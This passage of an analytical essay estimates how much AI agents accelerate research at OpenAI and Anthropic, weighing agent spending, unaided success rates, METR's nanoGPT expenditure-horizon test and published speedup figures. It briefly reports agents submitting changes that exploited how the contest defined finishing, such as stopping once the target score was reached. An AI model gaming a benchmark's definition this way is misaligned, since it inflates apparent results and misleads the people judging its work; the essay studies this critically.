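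Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* gets the growth rate in its title from trend lines fitted to the spending. Text output grew about as fast. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the small pieces of text that models write) in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's research plainly didn't become 50 times faster in those seven months.

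Spending can rise without any extra work. If a researcher switches to a model that costs twice as much per token, their daily spending doubles for the same number of tokens. OpenAI says the increase could come from greater activity, more expensive models, changes in how models behave, or changes in the software around them.

Another problem with running time is that it measures hours rather than results. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug. If an hour of agent work were worth as much as an hour of a colleague's, OpenAI's research staff would in effect have been 6.7 times its human size in October. With Ho and Whitfill's exponent of about one third on the number of staff, that gives a multiplier of 1.9. An agent-hour could be worth much more or much less than a human one, so 1.9 is neither an upper nor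 a lower bound. But the calculation shows that the multiplier can be much smaller than the ratio of hours.

Comparing companies by agent running time is also risky. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, nearly twice OpenAI's ratio for the same month. But Anthropic's figure covers employees generally, while OpenAI's covers only its research organization, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic's research had sped up more.

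### Code and experiments

The November report lists lines of code changed and the number of experiments as outputs. For a multiplier, they are better described as activity, since both can increase without any progress toward a better algorithm. OpenAI acknowledges that code is easy to count but hard to interpret. The same is true of Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged lines.

Experiment counts are a closer measure of progress, because researchers make most of their progress by testing ideas. Among people who ran experiments, the number per person in August 2026 was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose as Codex use grew, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly over the period. The multiplier holds experiment compute fixed, so a company that doubles its compute and runs twice as many experiments of the same size hasn't raised its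 multiplier. A simple count also gives a five-minute check the same weight as a large training run.

On August 7, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run a model called Astra after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI then examined its computing for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Within a week, the amount used for Astra-class models, the company's most advanced, fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the loss, so total use fell by only about 2%. A measure of total activity would therefore have barely reflected the cut to work on the most advanced models.

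A decline in requests for technical help may be more informative. Researchers now post fewer of these requests in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels, and the company doesn't think the requests have moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers needed this help anyway, unlike work they take on only because AI has made it easy. The change also saves time for the staff who used to answer questions. The decline still doesn't provide a multiplier, because nobody has published how many hours are saved or how people use them.

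### What researchers would give up

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute.

These answers can be turned into rough multipliers. If people would give up at most 40% of their team's staff to keep agents, a team with agents and 60% of its staff achieves about as much as the full team without them. That is a parallel labor gain of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, which gives a multiplier of about 1.19 with an exponent of one third. By the same reasoning, if they would give up at most 30% of their compute, having agents is equivalent to having 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, times the compute. This gives a multiplier of about 1.17 with Greenblatt's compute exponent of 0.45, and about 1.27 with Ho and Whitfill's exponent of two thirds.

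All three results are modest for researchers who use thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day. The trade was hypothetical, but people may still have been reluctant to give up colleagues, so their answers may be too low. The answers may also be too high, because a team that has reorganized its work around agents would lose time just from switching back.

OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores the models that the research produces, is the output measure closest to progress itself. Its slope shows the visible pace of progress but not the cause. The index also lags behind the research. Agent use at OpenAI roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October, but an idea tested in October can't affect the index until it has gone into a new model.

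### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI estimates how often agents finish a task without anyone stepping in, because spending and running time don't measure whether agents do what researchers ask. From March to October, this rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

According to the September report, OpenAI made its earlier estimates by having an AI agent review researchers' sessions and classify the outcomes. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. A method like this probably covers judgment less well than execution, because a plausible but mistaken analysis may never be found out, while a crashed program is easy to recognize as a failure. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so figures from the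 two reports shouldn't go on one trend line.

Unaided success is also a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. How much time agents save depends heavily on how long such interventions take. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and that instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. After a failure, the researcher might have to do the whole task by hand, or might rescue it with another half hour of help:

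| Unaided success rate | Task speedup if failures mean starting over | Task speedup if half an hour of help is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1.1x | 3.4x |
| 46% | 1.4x | 3.9x |
| 79% | 2.7x | 5.0x |

OpenAI's success rates are compatible with either case. In the first, agents saved almost no time in March and a useful amount in October. In the second, they were already very helpful in March, and doubling the success rate made little difference.

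Researchers' choices about which tasks to delegate can also affect the success rates, as OpenAI acknowledges. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models and serving them to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring made up a fifth of them, the overall rate would be 36%. If monitoring grew to half, the rate would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder work, which would hide a real improvement.

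Learning what to delegate is still a gain for the company, and the multiplier should include it. But that gain stops growing once people know what agents are good at, whereas the models could keep improving.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used OpenAI's success rates to criticize forecasts of a fast takeoff. Naam estimated the length of task that agents can complete with 80% reliability, both at OpenAI and on benchmarks. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September, 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes). Naam suggests that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, while research is messier.

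Some of the gap probably has other causes. Researchers may ask for things nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses, and a task doesn't count as an unaided success if a person makes even one correction. But the gap is a factor of 133, so it could shrink a lot and still be large. The criticism also applies to the AI Futures Model, which relies on METR's time horizon.

### The phases of research

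Monitoring and serving code are two tasks among many. To see what agents do across the whole of its research, OpenAI sorted the text they generate using a list from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks they involve, but its descriptions are too broad to track automation in AI research. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six phases:

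- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training and tests, and keep hardware and deployed models working.
- Analyze experiments, models and other people's work.
- Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure made up the largest share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. By August, the agents were writing more in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

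This probably exaggerates how little agents do in the first phase, because a decision to cancel a project can fit in one sentence while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. However, OpenAI's description of its own work also suggests that agents do little in this phase. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system, pause it or deploy it. In the interviews for the November report, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

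The second phase may be starting to change. The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of AI in coming up with ideas. As with Anthropic's interviews about Mythos Preview, credit for an idea doesn't show how much AI sped it up.

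Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task on its own. At level 3, AI does large parts of the work, but a person directs it closely, makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a broad request, and a person supervises. Anthropic used this scale to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or higher in August, and none had reached level 5. Roughly two thirds of the work was therefore at level 3, where people still made the decisions.

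To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level, so the model was rating its own contribution. Epoch AI calls its own first ratings quite subjective, and it doesn't know which tasks AI would have to automate to set off an intelligence explosion. Some tasks might disappear, since AIs that can share information directly, for example, may not need to write each other memos.

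### Execution and judgment

Two of Anthropic's tests compare how well models carry out a plan and how well they choose one. In the first, a model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. The model can rewrite and time the code any number of times. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

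Anthropic warns against reading 52x as a speedup of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code is. Comparing the result with those of other models and people is more informative, and shows that Mythos Preview is far better than a skilled person at this sort of task when the goal and scoring method are fixed in advance.

The second test used records of researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked the models for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the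 time.

It is relatively easy to improve on a choice already identified as a mistake, and Anthropic says the test isn't a fair comparison of human and AI judgment. When the company repeated it with 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both percentages applied to the same model, researchers would have to go wrong in 68% of all decisions for the judge to prefer the model's suggestions half the time (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% = 50%). A company that let such a model overrule its staff every time would probably make its research worse. A model that could also recognize when a researcher was going wrong would be much more valuable, but the test didn't measure that ability.

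AI systems' weak judgment may not prevent a large speedup. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. But people still have to decide which attempts are worth making, and a bad choice wastes a lot of computing power when a single experiment uses a large share of a company's chips.

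### When the slowest phase takes over

As agents speed up some phases, the others take up more of researchers' time. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work, and agents speed up every phase except the first. All the numbers are invented:

| Phase | Hours by hand | With early agents | With better agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Design | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Build | 40 | 8 | 1 |
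| Run | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Analyze | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Communicate | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 43 | 23 |
| Labor speedup | 1x | 2.3x | 4.3x |
| Share of time spent deciding | 10% | 23% | 43% |

Early agents save 32 hours in the Build phase. Better agents make that phase another eight times faster, but this saves only seven more hours because little of the work was left. Deciding takes ten hours throughout, so its share of the job grows from minor to the largest. By Amdahl's law, the labor speedup could not exceed 10 even if every other phase became instant. Under Greenblatt's rule, a speedup of 10 would give a multiplier of about 3.5.

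The example assumes that deciding takes no longer than before, which may be optimistic. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck for agents' output at Anthropic. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their week to read everything their agents produce. Many have started to supervise agents as they work and to build tools for keeping track of them. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy than on technical expertise. In the example, if better agents produced so many results that deciding took 20 hours instead of 10, the total would rise to 33 hours and the speedup would fall from 4.3 to 3.

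By the same arithmetic, automating the last phase is unusually valuable. If early agents had also cut deciding from ten hours to one, the labor speedup would have risen from 2.3 to 2.9. With the better agents, the same improvement would raise it from 4.3 to 7.1. A company's success rates on coding tasks could therefore climb for a year with less and less effect on its progress, which could then speed up sharply when models learned to choose projects well.

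## Signs of acceleration in research results

Faster coding and more experiments speed up research only if people discover more as a result. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) brings together public records of new software vulnerabilities, solved mathematical problems and faster algorithms. METR looked for steeper slopes in these records from January 2026, when it thought the effects of AI might become visible. It counted every advance, whether or not AI contributed, so the records show the visible pace of progress and not a multiplier. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

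METR found a sharp acceleration in vulnerability discovery, a likely one in mathematics, and no clear one in optimization. Of the three fields, optimization is the closest to AI research.

### Vulnerabilities and theorems

The number of known security flaws rose quickly both in single projects and in large public databases:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
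|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11x | At least 46% |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8x | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8x | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5x | 1% |

These counts have some of the same problems as lines of code. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more known flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Exploitation can come months or years after disclosure, so that gap may narrow. The counts also depend on spending. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing flaws, and fear of AI may have led companies to spend more on ordinary searches too.

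Counting papers is an even worse way to measure discovery than counting bugs. Mathematicians posted 743 preprints in combinatorics in July 2026, about twice as many as in January, but nobody knows how many of them matter. METR also checked lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance, so that nobody could add an easy question after solving it. By August, AI had helped with three entries in 2026, which were the Jacobian conjecture, from a list of 18 problems that Stephen Smale published in 1998, and one problem and half of another from Ben Green's list of 100. METR called this weak evidence because mathematicians had already been solving almost two of Green's problems a year.

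Results from the following months show the acceleration in mathematics much more clearly. In November 2026 AI helped solve two more of Smale's problems. One was the Riemann hypothesis. The other was to find a method for linear programming (choosing the best plan under a set of constraints) whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, describes OpenAI's solution to the second problem in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). AI has now helped solve three of Smale's problems in one year, whereas people had solved four without AI in 28 years.

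That fall, AI also produced major results about algorithms. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, OpenAI proved that computing a Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, takes about n × √(log n) steps in the standard model instead of n × log n, according to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026).

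These results concern how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so they don't necessarily make today's programs faster. For a million numbers, the new Fourier method would take about 4.5 times fewer steps if the two formulas had the same hidden constants, but they may not. Although the results are strong evidence that AI can make discoveries, they do little to show that it is making AI training more efficient.

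Mathematics also needs no experiment compute. A proof checker can verify an argument on an ordinary computer, whereas testing a new training method at full scale can cost millions of dollars. Extra labor should therefore speed up mathematics much more than it speeds up AI research.

### No clear change in optimization

METR chose seven series in which people have made frequent improvements to some measure of efficiency:

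| Series | What people try to improve | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a set standard | Regular gains since September 2025, with five contributions credited to AI |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip | AI cut the record by about 23%, which is not unusually large for this contest |
| Hutter Prize | Size of a compressed Wikipedia file | No new record since October 2023 |
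| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial solver for planning problems | Yearly gains of 13%, 9%, 13% and 1% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to standard planning problems | Largest waves of improvement in 2019 and 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | Steady gains of about 50 rating points a year |
| Matrix multiplication | Theoretical limit on the steps needed for very large matrices | Tiny gains since 2010, all by people |

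Some of these series could hardly have shown an acceleration by August. Gurobi had no 2026 release yet, and the Hutter Prize has too few entries. The two training contests are the most relevant, because reaching the same performance with less compute on fixed hardware is algorithmic progress. In nanoGPT, progress nearly stopped from January to August 2025 and then resumed. METR can't rule out that nanoGPT contributors were using AI without mentioning it.

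In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new best results on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. The result is still puzzling, because METR would have expected a technique like that to speed up the whole field.

METR suggests that people may have spent far more on AI for finding bugs, that AI may be worse at optimization relative to humans, or that poor data may hide a change. AI companies may also be keeping their improvements secret, which is plausible for training methods because they are commercially valuable. Anthropic has limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier language models, so outsiders may have weaker assistants than the company's own researchers.

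Progress on the chess program Stockfish hasn't accelerated either, and secrecy doesn't explain that, because an AI company has little to gain from hiding a better version. More likely, either too little money has been spent on using agents to improve it, or the agents aren't capable enough. One way to find out which is to spend a lot of money on agents and see how far they get.

### The expenditure horizon

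METR proposed a measure called the "expenditure horizon" and tried it with nanoGPT. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent. Below that budget, a company gets more improvement per dollar from the agent.

Suppose human labor costs $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time. An agent achieves a 1.2% cut with its first $1,000 and then finds nothing else. At $1,000 the agent is well ahead, since people would achieve only 0.4% for the same money. At $3,000 people would also achieve 1.2%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000.

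METR roughly estimates that each 1% cut in nanoGPT's training time costs $2,500 in labor. Two prolific contributors said that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and together cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every contribution. After correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate, METR got about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

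METR then let six models try to beat a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds of training time. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with access to 32 chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when METR retested it. Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The horizons ranged from $0 to a little over $3,000, which is small compared with the roughly $250,000 worth of labor people had put into the contest.

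The exact horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labor:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human labor is 2.5 times cheaper than METR assumed, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls by a factor of 27. The size of the improvement is easier to trust, and it was modest under any assumption. METR's setup was wasteful, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that a more efficient setup would have raised the maximum improvement much.

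Even the 1% and 1.5% figures somewhat overstate the agents' progress, because the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's. Some of the rejected changes exploited how the contest defined finishing, for example by stopping as soon as the model reached the target score. The maintainer liked a few ideas, including GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

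METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly collects the fruit it can reach, and running it again doesn't double the harvest because the remaining fruit is too high. This could explain why companies can report many real discoveries by AI while the overall pace hardly changes. It also suggests that a better model could make a sudden difference by reaching ideas that earlier models couldn't.

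The test covers only agents working alone. People working with agents might improve nanoGPT much faster than people or agents could separately, and that gain would count toward the multiplier. The contest has an exact score and runs that take less than two minutes. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", which few researchers at a frontier company would say about their own work. As Davidson points out, some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so a 1% gain in the contest might translate to a larger or smaller gain at the frontier. AI companies have also released stronger models since METR ran the test.

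### An acceleration that agents didn't cause

AI companies mainly want more capable models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability directly. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterward. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The second slope is 1.85 times the first, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The change could have happened anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

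The pace of progress nearly doubled while the multiplier was close to 1. AI agents can't have caused much of the speedup, because Claude Code didn't come out until 2025 and earlier tools probably gave researchers only modest help.

New training methods are a better explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicts later results. On three of the measures, two lines fitted best, one for models trained to reason at length and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the data don't show how capabilities will grow next.

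The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily use reinforcement learning. The fourth, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. Progress could have sped up on checkable tasks without speeding up much elsewhere, including on the judgment that research requires.

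*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that measures of AI capability, unlike degrees Celsius, don't have units of equal size. If a point near 150 on an index represents a smaller improvement than a point near 120, the line could get steeper without any acceleration. The research progress multiplier avoids this problem in principle because it compares times rather than scores, but estimating it from the slope of an index reintroduces the problem.

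### Compute, training methods and AI help

Since 2025, AI help has also become a serious possible cause of faster progress, and it raises the same curve as larger training runs and better methods. For example, Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview represents about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index. He considers four possible explanations for the jump: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, models learning general skills for acting on their own, or AI making researchers much faster.

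Todd favors a fluke and extra compute as explanations. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as the previous model, which suggests that it was much larger, and a company can't keep increasing size at that rate. Todd also doubts that AI helped researchers enough to explain the acceleration. If it made them 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast, not three times. A fluke looks less likely now because Anthropic's later models have stayed above the old trend line, but a lasting increase in compute could also explain that.

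METR had much more data for its October assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. The result for Anthropic depends partly on models that outsiders can't use. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

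METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that part of the acceleration comes from this additional compute.

In Greenblatt's formula, if labor and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labor. The same 1.9-fold increase in pace then implies that AI made progress 1.3 times as fast (1.9^0.44), rather than 1.7 times (1.9^0.8).

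The lower figure is closer to the multiplier, which holds experiment compute fixed. It is also the better guide to a takeoff driven by software alone, since a company can't keep multiplying its compute without more chips. METR's figure is reasonable for explaining why Anthropic sped up, if AI caused the additional spending and so deserves credit for it.

The snapshot of compute allocation that Anthropic released in September doesn't settle the disagreement, because attributing an acceleration requires figures from before and after it began.

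### Kaplan's loss curves

Jared Kaplan's December 2026 essay provides a way to separate some of the causes. It includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a similar record in November and proposed that companies use loss to help set limits on how fast they advance.

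Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. That is a drawback for setting limits but useful for working out where gains came from. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these examples from the essay:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

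From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss barely changed, so nearly all of that gain came after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. This supports Epoch AI's view that reasoning training drove the acceleration. These comparisons don't measure how much AI helped people develop either stage of training.

Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in 2025. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. If Anthropic used those larger models to help train the smaller ones, the smaller models' own training compute would understate the total compute needed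 to make them.

Kaplan's account makes it harder to attribute all of the acceleration to bigger training runs. But compute could still be a cause, because finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments need compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The public sees these changes late. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the newest scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. With real models, companies' release delays add to that time.

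### What a 1% saving is worth

Developers sometimes name specific improvements that AI made, which avoids the problem of working out whether AI was responsible. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test programs, had made an important part of Gemini's code 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, it falls by 1% about every two days. AlphaEvolve's saving was therefore equal to about two days of ordinary progress. To double the pace of algorithmic progress, AI would have to add about 180 savings of that size every year.

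The sixfold figure is uncertain. The nanoGPT record implies a slower rate of roughly 2.5-fold a year, since training time fell about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026. At that rate, a 1% saving is worth about four days of progress. This uncertainty also affects forecasts. In the simulations for *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, with compute and human labor held fixed, acceleration became self-sustaining 49% of the time, and the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether it would.

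More recent examples are larger. OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with launching and monitoring a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. If that counted fully as algorithmic progress, it would be worth about four weeks of progress at the sixfold rate. But more efficient text generation mostly reduces the cost of running a model, and it helps training only where models generate text as they learn. It is also unclear from OpenAI's description how much of the idea came from the model and how long people would have taken to make the same improvement.

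## Published estimates from 2024 to 2026 on one scale

Published estimates of how much AI speeds up work at leading AI companies range from a factor of 1.05 to a factor of 12. The range is wide partly because AI improved a lot over the two years they cover, and partly because some estimates describe a whole company's progress while others describe one person's work over a week.

AI 2027 put the research progress multiplier at 1.13 in April 2025, relative to a company with only AI from 2023 or earlier, and projected 1.21 for August and 1.30 for December. Its forecasters also polled five researchers between November 2024 and March 2025, four of whom worked at frontier companies at the time. Their answers ranged from just over 1.05 to 2, with a median of 1.2. Based on the other responses on the form, the forecasters thought at least two of the five had confused faster labor with faster progress.

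In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave perhaps "a 15-20% total factor speed up", up from maybe 5% six months earlier. Economists use "total factor" to describe output measured against all inputs together, so he probably meant the overall pace of progress.

Greenblatt's figures for the same months are mostly about labor. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he estimated that the serial speedup of engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by the start of April. In his post for Redwood Research after the Mythos announcement, his estimates for Anthropic were 1.75 for engineering and 1.55 for all technical work. He expected Anthropic to be gaining more than OpenAI, and OpenAI substantially more than Google DeepMind, unless DeepMind's staff were mostly using Anthropic's models.

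Todd settled on a labor multiplier of 1.6, citing Greenblatt and a similar estimate the AI Futures Project had given him. He also reasoned from METR's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 14-hour tasks half of the time but reached an 80% success rate only on one-hour tasks. Since research is messier than those tests, he thought researchers could automate less than half of their work, which would usually keep the speedup below 2.

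Estimates from the second half of 2026 are higher. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

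METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, calculated that a doubling would require algorithmic progress to go two to three times faster if training runs keep growing at their old pace. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the required labor speedup is the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

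| Date | Source | Company | Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 to Mar 2025 | Poll for AI 2027 | Several | Research progress multiplier | 1.2 (median) | Five researchers' opinions |
| Apr 2025 | AI 2027 | Leading company | Research progress multiplier | 1.13 | Judgment |
| Aug 2025 | Amodei, looking back | Anthropic | Overall progress | 1.05 | Judgment |
| Jan 2026 | AI Futures Project | Leading company | Parallel labor gain in coding | 1.8 | Judgment |
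| Jan 2026 | Greenblatt | OpenAI, Anthropic | Engineering, serial | 1.4 | Judgment |
| Feb 2026 | Amodei, to Patel | Anthropic | Overall progress | 1.15 to 1.2 | Judgment |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic staff | Anthropic | Own output on core projects | 4 | Poll of 130 |
| Early Apr 2026 | Greenblatt | OpenAI, Anthropic | Engineering, serial | 1.6 | Judgment |
| Apr 2026 | Greenblatt | Anthropic | All labor, serial | 1.55 | Judgment |
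| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Overall progress | "Well short of" 2 | Interviews, judgment |
| Spring 2026 | Todd | Anthropic | All labor | 1.6 | Greenblatt, METR's tests |
| Mid-2026 | Kokotajlo, for AI Futures Project | Leading companies | Coding | 2 | Surveys, trials, others' views |
| Jul 2026 | Kwa | Anthropic | All labor, serial | 2.5 | Code output |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Pace of research | Just under 2 | Internal indicators |
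| Nov 2026 | METR | Anthropic | Visible pace of progress | 2, about 80% of the rise from AI | Capability index, internal data |
| Nov 2026 | Cotra | Anthropic | All labor, serial | 4 to 9, perhaps 10 | METR's finding |
| Fall 2026 | Anthropic staff | Anthropic | Own output | 12 | Informal self-reports |

### Converting the figures

Greenblatt's rule gives an overall progress speedup of 2/3 × S^0.55 + 1/3, where S is the serial labor speedup. Kwa's estimate of S = 2.5 gives a multiplier of 2.5^0.55, or 1.66, and an overall progress speedup of 2/3 × 1.66 + 1/3, or 1.44.

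Amodei's 1.2 needs the reverse conversion. Subtracting the third of progress that comes from larger training runs and dividing by two thirds gives a multiplier of (1.2 − 1/3) ÷ (2/3), or 1.3. The labor speedup is then 1.3^(1/0.55), or 1.6.

Figures for coding or engineering alone must first be converted to all labor. Greenblatt's April estimates, 1.75 for engineering and 1.55 for all labor, fit a rule that raises the engineering figure to the power 0.78. Applied to his earlier 1.6, this rule gives 1.45 for all labor and so 1.15 for overall progress, the bottom of his own range. The AI Futures Project's 1.8 is a multiplier on the number of engineers rather than on their speed. In its model, the serial speedup is roughly the square root of the parallel one, so 1.8 becomes 1.34 for coding and about 1.26 for all labor.

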